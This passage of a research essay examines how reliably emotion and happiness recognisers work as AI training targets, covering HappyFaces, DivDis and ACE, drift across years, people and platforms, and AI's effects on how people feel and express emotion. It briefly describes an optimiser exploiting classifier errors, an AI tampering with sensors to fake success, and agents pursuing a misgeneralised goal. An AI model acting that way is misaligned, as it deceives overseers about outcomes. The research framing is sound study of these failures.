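Defenders also distinguish ordinary inputs from inputs that an optimiser has found. Suppose a classifier is wrong about one possible scene in a million. A monitor that receives 10,000 ordinary scenes has about a 1% chance of meeting an error. A system that searches a billion scenes for the highest score will come across about a thousand errors, and it will select one if any of them scores higher than the scenes of truly happy people. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, make the general point that selecting for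 a proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal.

The critics have shown that a good classifier can handle a strange case, but not that it would stay reliable when inputs are chosen by searching for its mistakes. In the test with the language model, a person thought of the molecular smiley face and described it in plain words, so the input did not come from such a search.

### HappyFaces

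Developers can have an algorithm find several rules that fit the training data and then ask a person which one they meant. In 2022 the British company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a benchmark for this approach in which each image shows a face with a word written across it.

In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and all the other faces have the word "SAD". A classifier could score perfectly on these images by looking at the mouth or by reading the word. A second set of images has no labels and includes all four combinations, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". An algorithm has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told that these are the two concepts.

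The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images in which the face and word conflict. A lower mix rate gives the algorithm fewer clues. Aligned AI tested the resulting pairs of classifiers on images divided equally among the four combinations of face and word. If both classifiers read only the word, they would score 1.0 on words and 0.5 on expressions, an average of 0.75, so only a score above 0.75 shows that an algorithm has begun to separate the two concepts. The company's best method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

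One human answer can then settle which concept was meant. The system shows a person an image on which its two classifiers disagree, such as a frowning face marked "HAPPY", and asks for the label. It keeps the expression classifier if the person answers "sad" and the one that reads the word if the person answers "happy". In a collection of 10,000 images with a mix rate of 10%, that answer determines how the system will label all 1,000 conflicting images, whereas an ordinary request for a label would settle only one.

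This works because the developer can see both the mouth and the word in the picture, and knows which of them the system is supposed to track. The method is harder to apply to feelings. If one candidate rule tracks smiles and another tracks happiness, an unhappy person who smiles politely would distinguish them, but the developer can't tell from the photograph that the person is unhappy, so that information has to come from the person.

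The benchmark is also easier than real use because it fixes the number of concepts at two. The labels on real faces might fit many rules, based on mouths, eyes, lighting or the occasion, and an answer can only help choose among the rules the algorithm has found.

### How an algorithm finds a second rule

Simply training two networks is not enough, because both tend to learn whichever rule is simplest. The algorithm in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, called DivDis, trains two classifiers that share most of one network. Both must fit the labels, and a penalty pushes their answers on the unlabelled data towards statistical independence. The penalty is the mutual information between the two answers $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$,

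$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero if one answer gives no information about the other. Rewarding plain disagreement would be a mistake, because a classifier could then just reverse the other's answers while using the same feature.

Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the labelled images, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. Two independently trained networks identified only 34.8% of birds correctly in their worst combination of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, using 16 labels to choose between its classifiers. These labels were for the images on which the classifiers differed most. With four labels, DivDis outperformed two other methods that used 128.

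The independence penalty can favour the wrong pair of classifiers when conflicts are rare. Suppose half the faces in a collection smile, half the words are "HAPPY", and face and word conflict in 10% of the images (a mix rate of 10%). The correct pair of classifiers then agrees on 90% of the images, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits. A wrong pair that disagrees on half the images can have a mutual information of zero, and so a lower penalty. The correct pair is independent only at a mix rate of 50%.

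*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) removed this assumption with a method, ACE, that needs only a minimum for the mix rate. Given 1,000 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, ACE picks the 50 images that the first classifier leans most towards labelling "not happy" and the second "happy", and the 50 with the strongest lean the other way. It trains both classifiers to be more confident in those answers and does not use the other 900 images. The answers serve as *pseudo-labels*, which are labels produced by a model and then used for training. As training proceeds, a slight initial difference between the classifiers can grow until they have learned two separate concepts.

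Across six collections of images and text, ACE with a minimum of 10% was the best method when the true mix rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it was the best at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. On a version of the bird photographs that included a few conflicting examples among the labelled images, an ordinary classifier scored 51.1% on its worst combination, DivDis scored 67.7% and ACE scored 70.9%. The difference between ACE and DivDis was well within the variation between runs.

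Developers who use ACE therefore have to know roughly how often the concepts conflict. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate this without labels, but they chose its threshold using the test answers. They also warn that the two classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* likewise found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the unlabelled data they receive.

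Another test is closer to using a recogniser as a reward. It involves *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system makes sensors show a good outcome that did not happen. ACE had to distinguish real successes from faked ones without labels for the cases where tampering was possible. The best existing method did better on both datasets, but ACE came within a percentage point of it on one.

All of this requires existing unlabelled examples that fit one concept but not the other. Developers could collect edited faces from the video-call app soon after it changed, but they could not collect molecular smiley faces until a machine had built some. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way of training AI agents that does not require developers to know the unwanted goal in advance. But it assumes that they can train the agent in situations where the intended and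 unwanted goals lead to different behaviour, and can reward it reliably there.

### Choosing without a human answer

Aligned AI has also claimed success without any new feedback. Its test case was CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers move the coin, agents tend to ignore it and run to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, calls this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

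*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that an agent using ACE learned to go for the coin without new information about rewards. According to Fortune (2023), the agent formed two hypotheses about its goal and needed 50 examples with the coin in different places.

The result is impressive engineering, but the agent can't have discovered what its designers wanted. If they had wanted it to run to the right, the training rewards and the 50 new examples would have been the same, and the agent would still have gone for the coin. The choice came from an assumption in the method that happened to match the designers' intention, whereas with HappyFaces it comes explicitly from a human's answer.

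### Concept extrapolation and value generalisation

HappyFaces and ACE belong to a programme that Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, calls *concept extrapolation*. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes it as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to situations where things are different. One example is an AI that knows what a hot dog is and then sees an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread.

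Most human concepts refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. Franklin and colleagues call it *model splintering* when changes in the world separate those features, and they illustrate it with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good definition because the person also became permanently unresponsive and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, and a police AI using the old definition would have arrested them. Happiness is presumably also such a bundle, usually including smiles, cheerful talk, good sleep and a high score on a questionnaire.

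Franklin and colleagues propose extending the concept while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, which requires continued learning during use. It is hard to say which features carry the meaning. For death, people eventually settled on brain death, and Franklin and colleagues expect that definition to change again if doctors learn to repair brains. An AI could have pointed out that the old features no longer occurred together, but it could not have learned from any amount of data about hearts and brains which features the law ought to follow.

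Armstrong returned to the subject in 2026, calling it *value generalisation*. He wants an AI to notice when a situation goes beyond what its values were trained on, work out which concepts matter there, and extend them or ask a person a well-chosen question. He argues that today's language models are good at discussing concepts but poor at noticing when a description is misleading.

As an example, Armstrong retold the story of Diogenes, who answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by producing a plucked chicken. His version described the chicken only as a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow". Anthropic's Claude concluded that the creature was human, despite recognising the resemblance to the old story. This was a single prompt, which Armstrong had deliberately made misleading. A commenter objected that anyone who saw the chicken would have far more to go on than a few words.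 But a text-based recogniser has only the description, which may omit important details.

The work on value generalisation is still mostly a plan. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) hopes to produce new benchmarks and demonstrations on toy problems, among other outputs, with a small team. *Learning Theory*, an agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, also treats how inductive biases shape generalisation as a topic for research.

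Armstrong thinks values are harder to extend to new cases than factual concepts, because an AI can test a factual concept against the world but has no comparable test for a value. Extending a happiness classifier raises both problems. If people start to smile less, developers can ask them how they feel and correct the rule. But if a new drug or an AI companion gives people a kind of contentment that none of the original labels covered, someone has to decide whether to count it as happiness.

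## How much accuracy is lost across years, people and settings

Few studies have followed recognisers over several years. The fullest uses GLOBEM, a collection of phone and wearable data described in *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It covers students at one American university in the springs of 2018 to 2021, a period that includes the abrupt change in daily life at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depression detectors that worked moderately well within one year were little better than guessing in another. This drop is harder to explain because many of the students were also different from one year to the next.

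### Four years of students

For ten weeks each spring, undergraduates used a phone app that logged their location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and wore a fitness tracker that recorded steps and sleep. In total, 497 students took part, some in more than one year. They answered a few questions about depression and anxiety every week and filled in a longer depression questionnaire at the end. The recogniser's task was to predict from the previous four weeks of behaviour whether a student's answers indicated at least mild symptoms. 47% of the weekly reports and 40% of the final ones did.

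The researchers tested 18 algorithms, some in several versions. Nine came from earlier studies of depression detection, and most of the others were methods for *domain generalisation*, which means learning patterns that also hold in unseen datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Algorithm | Same students, later weeks | Unseen year | Across the start of the pandemic | Returning students, another year |
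|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best within a year | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
| Best domain-generalisation method (Reorder) | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Average of all 25 versions | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The algorithm that did best within a single year looks for behaviours that occur together in particular contexts, but it was useless in an unseen year. Reorder, which learns partly by putting shuffled stretches of data back in order, kept about a third of its advantage over chance in an unseen year and a fifth across the start of the pandemic. Even Xu and colleagues, who developed Reorder, call it far from ready for practical use.

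The pandemic does not clearly explain the loss of accuracy, although students' daily step counts fell by nearly half during it. Models tested on an unseen year had always been trained on data that included another year from the same side of the pandemic, yet their average score was no better than when models were trained on one side and tested on the other. Ordinary differences between years may have been enough to make the models fail, or the models may have had too little skill for the pandemic to make them visibly worse. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the average score within a single year was only 0.56.

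The disruption also had nothing to do with AI. GLOBEM shows that recognisers of this kind can fail when daily life changes, but it does not estimate how fast AI systems change daily life. Some of the accuracy loss may also come from the labels, because the 2018 students answered a different weekly questionnaire.

In all four years, students who slept less and unlocked their phones more at night tended to report more symptoms. These correlations were among the strongest that kept the same direction throughout, but Xu and colleagues give their size only as above 0.1, where 1 would be perfect. A recogniser built on them would have some useful information every year, but probably not much.

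### Separating time from people

In the within-year test, a model trains on the first 80% of each student's data and predicts the rest. In the unseen-year test, many of the students are new as well. The fall from 0.691 to 0.502 therefore combines the effects of a new year and new people.

Testing on returning students removes the second effect, but accuracy hardly improved. The algorithm that had been best within a year scored 0.494 on students whose data from a different year were in its training set. Reorder did somewhat better with returning students than in an unseen year, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may handle changes in one person over time more easily than differences between people. That may be true, and these models were also trained on fewer people, but an average of 0.52 against 0.51 is weak evidence for it.

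Even the within-year scores may be too high. In *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018) showed how a model can score well by recognising the person instead of the mood. They used people's messages and social media posts to predict daily self-reports of wellbeing, and divided each person's days at random between training and testing. The model explained 48% of the variation in wellbeing scores, while a model given only the person's identity explained 66%.

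The researchers also trained models to tell high scores from low ones, using text in one group of people and phone sensors in another. The models were 42% to 50% accurate on people outside the training data, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was only 50% to 55% when "high" and "low" were defined relative to each person's own usual level, even for models trained on that same person.

A different flaw appeared when each prediction used 14 days of data. Tsakalidis and colleagues replaced the real data with random numbers and got much the same results. Neighbouring examples shared most of their days, so the model could match a test example to a training example from almost the same fortnight and predict the same label. GLOBEM's within-year test may have a milder form of this problem. Its questionnaires are weekly and each is paired with four weeks of data, so a student's last training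 example and first test example can share three weeks of data.

GLOBEM's tests do not include new students in a year the model has already seen. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that test in *OAK-Mind*. They pooled students from 2019 to 2021, trained five conventional methods on some of them and tested on the others. The task was to classify each student's depression score as improved, unchanged or worsened over at least 50 days. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.46, where chance is 0.33. The task differs from GLOBEM's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But these methods were weak on new people even without a new year, so the failure of GLOBEM's models in an unseen year can't be attributed to time alone.

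Recognisers are more accurate over time for people whose earlier data they were trained on. In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used data collected from 215 Dartmouth College students between 2017 and 2022. They trained models on the earliest 70% of each student's records and tested them on the last 20%, to forecast which of four levels of symptoms the student would report a week later. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.58, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each level equal weight. Including the student's identity as an input could raise a deep-learning model's score by more than 0.3.

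So training on a person's earlier data made predictions much more accurate, even on later data. But the model may have learned only that a particular student usually reports severe symptoms. That helps until the student recovers, when detecting a change matters most.

### The same people in a different situation

Accuracy can also fall within a single session. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, asked 111 students at an Indian institute to give a speech, join a group discussion and do an interview. Sensors recorded the students' heart activity and skin conductance, and the students rated their own anxiety after each task. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen anxious example higher than a randomly chosen calm one (0.5 is chance).

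The best model trained and tested on the speech scored 0.82. The best models trained on the speech and tested on the other activities scored 0.62 for the discussion and 0.60 for the interview. Models trained on the discussion always detected fewer than half of the anxious examples in the other two activities. All of these are the best results from 31 sets of features and five types of classifier, so a developer who had to choose the features and classifier in advance would probably do worse.

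Sahu and colleagues then took models trained on their own speech data and tested them on recordings of young adults giving speeches in another part of the world, and vice versa. The best scores averaged 0.62. Performance was about the same whether the population or the activity changed while the other stayed fixed.

Sahu and colleagues describe a study of 678 people in eight countries in which mood recognition models also performed poorly, whether they were trained on data from the same country or a different one. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on support for cancer survivors, notes that models personalised within a country can do much better. It recommends testing separately on new populations, on new people from a familiar population and with personalised models, because a single accuracy figure hides the differences.

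These results matter for AI because a new technology can change people's situation immediately. Someone who starts confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend is in a new setting from the first conversation, so a recogniser trained on talk between friends may lose accuracy long before people's habits of expression change.

### Language models and sensor data

Most of GLOBEM's original algorithms learned from numbers such as step counts, whose typical values differ from year to year. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a small language model describe two weeks of a student's behaviour in words, for instance how stable their routine was, and then predict the symptom score from the description alone. Training rewards the model when its final prediction is close to the student's self-reported score.

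On GLOBEM years left out of training, the average error for depression was 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.26 for Reorder. For anxiety it was 1.24, compared with 1.28 for the best earlier method. GPT-5, given the data directly and no training on the task, did worse than either, with errors of 1.68 and 1.37. (Fan and colleagues treat the yearly groups as having no students in common, but GLOBEM invited earlier participants back, so the model may have met some of them before.)

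The improvement is small, and it is hard to tell how good any of these models are because the comparison doesn't include a model that always guesses the same typical score. Fan and colleagues also trained their model on the Dartmouth data and tested it on GLOBEM, and vice versa. The error was nearly the same as when the training and test data came from one collection. This is encouraging if the verbal descriptions carry information about symptoms, but a model that mostly guesses typical scores would also transfer well if those scores are similar at both universities.

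*OAK-Mind* uses no task-specific training. Several copies of GPT-5.4 with different instructions examine changes in sleep, activity, movement and phone use, and another copy combines their assessments. The system then fills in the questionnaire with the answers it predicts the student would give. On the three-way task described above, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.57 for depression, compared with 0.46 for the best conventional method. For anxiety, the scores were 0.43 and 0.42.

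A system that never trained on one group of students cannot have picked up that group's quirks, which is an advantage. But the test was fairly small, with 124 students, and every method also received each student's earlier questionnaire score. That score is informative by itself, since a student who reported no symptoms cannot improve. Ji and colleagues did not test whether accuracy holds from one year to the next. Their system relies on published findings about how depression affects behaviour, and those findings could also go out of date.

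### Faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognize happiness partly from faces, but psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for six emotions, including anger and happiness, in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, how rarely people make that face when they don't feel the emotion, and whether the answers hold across situations and cultures.

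"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered", a 2019 review led by Lisa Feldman Barrett, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not consistently enough to infer emotion from the face alone. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. If so, a camera that detected every scowl would still miss more than 70% of anger, and it would raise false alarms because people also scowl when they concentrate. The review found that how people express the same emotion differs greatly between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. It also warned that many studies had exaggerated agreement by asking participants to match posed faces to a short list of emotion words.

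Other psychologists think this picture is too bleak. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and colleagues argued that six emotions, each with one standard face, poorly summarize what people express, and that studies of a richer set of expressions find more structure. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues applied a neural network to six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports. About 70% of this pattern was shared across 12 regions of the world.

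The two sides disagree less about the data than it might seem, because a pattern can be clear across six million videos even if any single face is weak evidence of what someone feels. The video study also did not ask people how they felt. Its network learned from observers' judgements, so the results show that the expressions observers perceive are associated with certain occasions. A guest smiling at a wedding could still be unhappy.

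Barrett's conclusion is more worrying for a fixed recogniser, although her review did not follow anyone's expressions over the years. If what a smile means depends on the situation, a change in people's situations can make the recogniser less accurate, even if people still make the same expressions in each situation.

Newer models combine faces with voice and words, which should help with ambiguous expressions. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still counts variation between people and contexts among the field's central challenges. Recent benchmarks suggest that culture is part of the difficulty. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested 17 models in seven languages on scenarios that evoke different emotions in different cultures. Models that handled a language consistently did not necessarily predict how its speakers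 would feel. *ArtECulture* (2026) found a Western bias in models' predictions of the emotions that artworks evoke. Training on examples from the benchmark reduced the errors more than supplying cultural facts did.

Both benchmarks test how well a model predicts what people would feel about something. Recognising what a particular person is feeling requires this knowledge, but neither benchmark measures how accurately a model does that.

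### Text on other platforms and in later years

Text classifiers for mental health lose much of their accuracy when applied to posts from a different website. Pall and Yadav (*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, 2026) trained four language models to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. On new posts from the collection used for training, AUROC was about 0.98. On Reddit comments, three of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69, and the highest-scoring of these had earlier training data that overlapped with the Reddit collection. The fourth scored 0.70, but it had been trained directly on that collection. On tweets, all four scored about 0.6.

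Much of that fall may come from the labels. The Reddit and Twitter collections were labelled for emotions, not mental-health conditions, so the researchers converted sadness to depression and anger to stress. A classifier that correctly judged an angry comment not to show stress would be marked wrong. Post length also differed, averaging 118 words in the original collection and 14 on Reddit. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, had earlier found substantial losses between platforms and warned that confounding factors in such datasets can make classifiers look better than they are. The causes they examined included changes in language and the delay between training and use, according to *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022).

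As years pass, language changes, and the labels used to test a mental-health classifier can also become outdated. Many datasets label someone as depressed if they once mentioned a diagnosis online. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers often apply this label to posts from a long period without checking whether it still holds. If a person has recovered, a classifier that correctly finds no depression in their recent posts is scored as wrong.

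Clearer measurements of ageing come from other kinds of text. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) tested classifiers that moderate online comments, training on one period and testing on another. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, dropped by up to 0.31 on later comments. Newer classifiers showed little or no loss on older comments. One explanation in the paper is that news vocabulary accumulates, so later comments still contain the old words along with new ones that earlier comments lack. The pandemic accounted for a significant part of the decline on later comments.

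This asymmetry is useful because a general mismatch between two sets of comments would probably reduce accuracy in both directions. If emotional language changes in the same way, tests on old data will make a new recogniser look safer than it is. The skull emoji may be a harder case because its newer meaning has largely replaced the older one.

Classifiers do not lose accuracy equally across classes or datasets. *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (2020) tracked classifiers of attitudes to vaccines on Twitter. They became worse at recognising negative messages, while their scores for positive and neutral messages stayed fairly stable. A classifier that declines in this way and is not updated could misjudge the trend in public opinion as well as individual messages. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) compared three collections of text and found that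 the loss depends on, among other things, the type of model and how quickly the language of the field changes.

### Whether pretrained encoders age better

Many recognisers now start from an *encoder*, a network already trained on a large general collection of text or images, which turns each input into a list of numbers. Developers can freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its output. The patterns the encoder learned from general data might go out of date more slowly than those learned from a few thousand labelled examples.

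Holzinger and Colletti trained models on data up to a certain year and tested them on later years. In one test, the models had to tell male from female students in a century of American school portraits. Networks specialised for images were the most accurate at first, at up to 93%, but some lost about 14 percentage points on later years. Models with frozen encoders were less accurate at first and lost 8 to 10 points. The image networks relied on fine details around the eyes, which distinguished the sexes well in the training years but less well later.

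Predicting a reviewer's star rating from the text of an Amazon review was the closest of their tasks to emotion recognition. The frozen encoders again had larger errors at first and mostly declined more slowly, but the specialised models still did better on future reviews. Even the specialised models that declined the most, which process each review word by word, had an average squared error of about 0.82 on those reviews, with the ratings weighted equally. The best frozen encoder had an error of 0.81 before any decline, and even the steadiest one's error rose by 0.04, so none of them can have averaged better than about 0.85.

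An encoder's steadiness on one task is also a poor guide to its steadiness on another. DeBERTa-v3, a language encoder from Microsoft, declined least on the reviews but lost 6.5 points when sorting scientific abstracts by subject, about twice as much as most of the other models. In the vaccine study, BERT, an earlier pretrained language model, scored higher than simpler classifiers but lost a similar share of its performance over time. Pretraining can raise a recogniser's initial performance or slow its decline, but developers still need labels from later years to find out which it has done.

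## How AI systems change what people feel and how they show it

AI contributed to few of the accuracy losses measured so far. AI systems could add to these losses by changing how people feel, changing the words they use, or making them guard their behaviour because they know software is assessing it. Experiments give some support for all three, but few have tested the effect on a recogniser's accuracy.

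### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

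On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels of each. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more often. The companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the preregistered research questions, which concerned voice and topic, not the amount of use.

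For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less lonely than people who typed. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer (about six minutes a day for the engaging voice, against four for text), so adjusting for time removes part of the voices' effect. The advantage shrank among heavy users.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of taking AI away instead, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half had to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again. The two-week group also met people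 in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. Some said that without it, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions instead. This makes the result plausible, but participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though adjusting for this gave similar estimates.

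Experiments often find that AI companions help people, at least for a while, but longer use could leave them with fewer or less satisfying friendships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment it covers, daily texting with a randomly chosen person helped more than texting with an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with an AI to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who talked to an AI that readily affirmed their views became less satisfied with their real social interactions.

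An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would do little harm to a recogniser by itself. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the top 20% count as lonely. If everyone's score falls by 0.1 standard deviations, about 17% remain above the cut-off. A classifier with the earlier sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 would then flag 22% of people instead of 24%. As long as lonely people express loneliness as before, this is label shift, and the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects it.

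The change in social contact could cause more trouble. GLOBEM's call and Bluetooth records partly reflect how many people a student meets, and a model trained on them might learn to associate few encounters with low mood. If students then start asking a chatbot for help instead of a classmate, they will have fewer encounters, and the model will predict lower moods even if they feel no worse. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, since contact changed without a detectable change in emotional state. But they did not run a recogniser on their participants, so the effect on accuracy is an inference.

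### Chatbot words in human speech

People have picked up some of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 800,000 podcast episodes that they had screened for unscripted speech. To estimate how common a word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022.

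In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Its use then fell to 15% below the estimate in the last six months of the data. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common (13 of them clearly) and eight became less common.

The study also included an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how someone speaks, which podcasts can't show. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two randomly chosen synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

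The experiment shows that people adopt a chatbot's words, at least for a few minutes. It is unclear whether they also adopt its words for sadness or anger, since "mug" and "delve" carry little emotion. If they do, a recogniser retrained on recent speech could learn habits that soon disappear. The use of "delve" has fallen, and some other chatbot habits may also fade within a year or two as models change and people learn to avoid words that sound like AI.

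### What a polished message still reveals

When someone expresses feelings in writing, AI can supply the words directly. People quoted in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) describe AI as a translator for feelings they have but can't put into words. Some also ask it to work out what they feel. An emotion recogniser that analyses the resulting message gets wording partly from the sender and partly from a language model.

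Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested how much AI-rewritten text reveals about its author. They had language models polish or rephrase texts by people whose traits they already knew, mostly from questionnaires. They then used classifiers trained on the original texts to infer the traits from the rewritten ones. For empathy, the F1 score fell from 0.657 on the originals to 0.603 on the rewritten texts. Random guessing scored 0.541, so the classifiers lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing. The rewritten texts also made authors seem older and less empathetic than they were.

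Empathy is a lasting trait rather than a passing state. The classifiers had also not been trained on rewritten text, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting removed the information or only put it in an unfamiliar form. If the information was still there, retraining would let the classifiers recover it.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, separated the two possibilities. They collected messages that people had annotated for distress, hostility and other signals, and asked four language models to polish each one before sending. They then compared a recogniser trained on the original messages with one trained on polished messages. The table shows the rank correlation between the recognisers' outputs and the annotations for Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose polishing did the most damage.

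| Signal | Original messages | Polished messages, fixed recogniser | Polished messages, retrained recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.830 | 0.345 | 0.533 |
| Politeness | 0.575 | 0.387 | 0.488 |
| Emotion intensity | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| Distress | 0.584 | 0.503 | 0.496 |

This is the closest measurement of a recogniser losing accuracy because of AI use itself, since both versions of a message have the same writer and the same feeling and differ only in the polishing.

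Retraining recovered 39% of the loss for toxicity and none of it for distress. The reason toxicity recovered only partly is fairly clear. The model that polished the messages removed profanity from 82% of those that contained it and exclamation marks from 71%, so a mildly dismissive comment and an openly hostile one could come out almost the same. No recogniser can tell two messages apart once their text is identical, just as none could pick out the distressed students who wrote exactly like their classmates. The retrained recogniser learned from at most 4,000 messages per signal, and a bigger one might recover more. But when Chen and Chen told a language model that the messages had been polished and asked it to judge the original writer, it closed only 6% of its own gap for toxicity.

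The result for distress is much weaker. It comes from only 372 essays, and the recogniser kept 86% of its original correlation, with a standard error of up to 7.7 percentage points, so the loss could be close to zero. The loss also depends on which model edits the text. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the words in a typical message, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, and distress was as easy to recognise after Qwen3-14B's edits as before.

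Polishing with Llama-3.1-8B also raised the recogniser's distress estimates, by 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest writers and 0.27 for the most distressed. A recogniser with a fixed threshold would therefore flag calm writers as distressed more often, even if it still ranked writers fairly well. Developers could fix part of this by raising the threshold, but only if they knew who had used an assistant, because the old threshold would still be right for everyone else.

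When polishing text with a language model hides an emotional signal, a recogniser is more likely to misjudge the people who polish. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator using a recogniser to find the most hostile tenth of writers when half of all writers polished their text with Llama-3.1-8B. The recogniser found 73% of the hostile writers who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished. The simulated ranking of writers by distress barely changed.

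Real senders might edit the software's version again or send it only to their boss, and the experiment has no data on either. How often people polish their writing also varies a lot by site. Chen and Chen cite estimates that about 38% of posts on some question-answering and blogging sites show signs of AI assistance, but under 3% on Reddit. A recogniser could therefore lose accuracy on one site and not on another, even if their users feel the same.

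### Performing for the software

People may also change their behaviour because an emotion recogniser is monitoring them. One teacher, whose employer used software to analyse her face and voice during remote lessons, controlled her expression and lowered her tone so that the software would not detect stress. A customer service representative was told to smile more when the software rated her as not perky enough. Workers in a study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues expected either to conform to such systems, for example by performing the right emotions, or to refuse them, for example by quitting. Quitting would also distort the data, because it would remove the people who mind the systems most.

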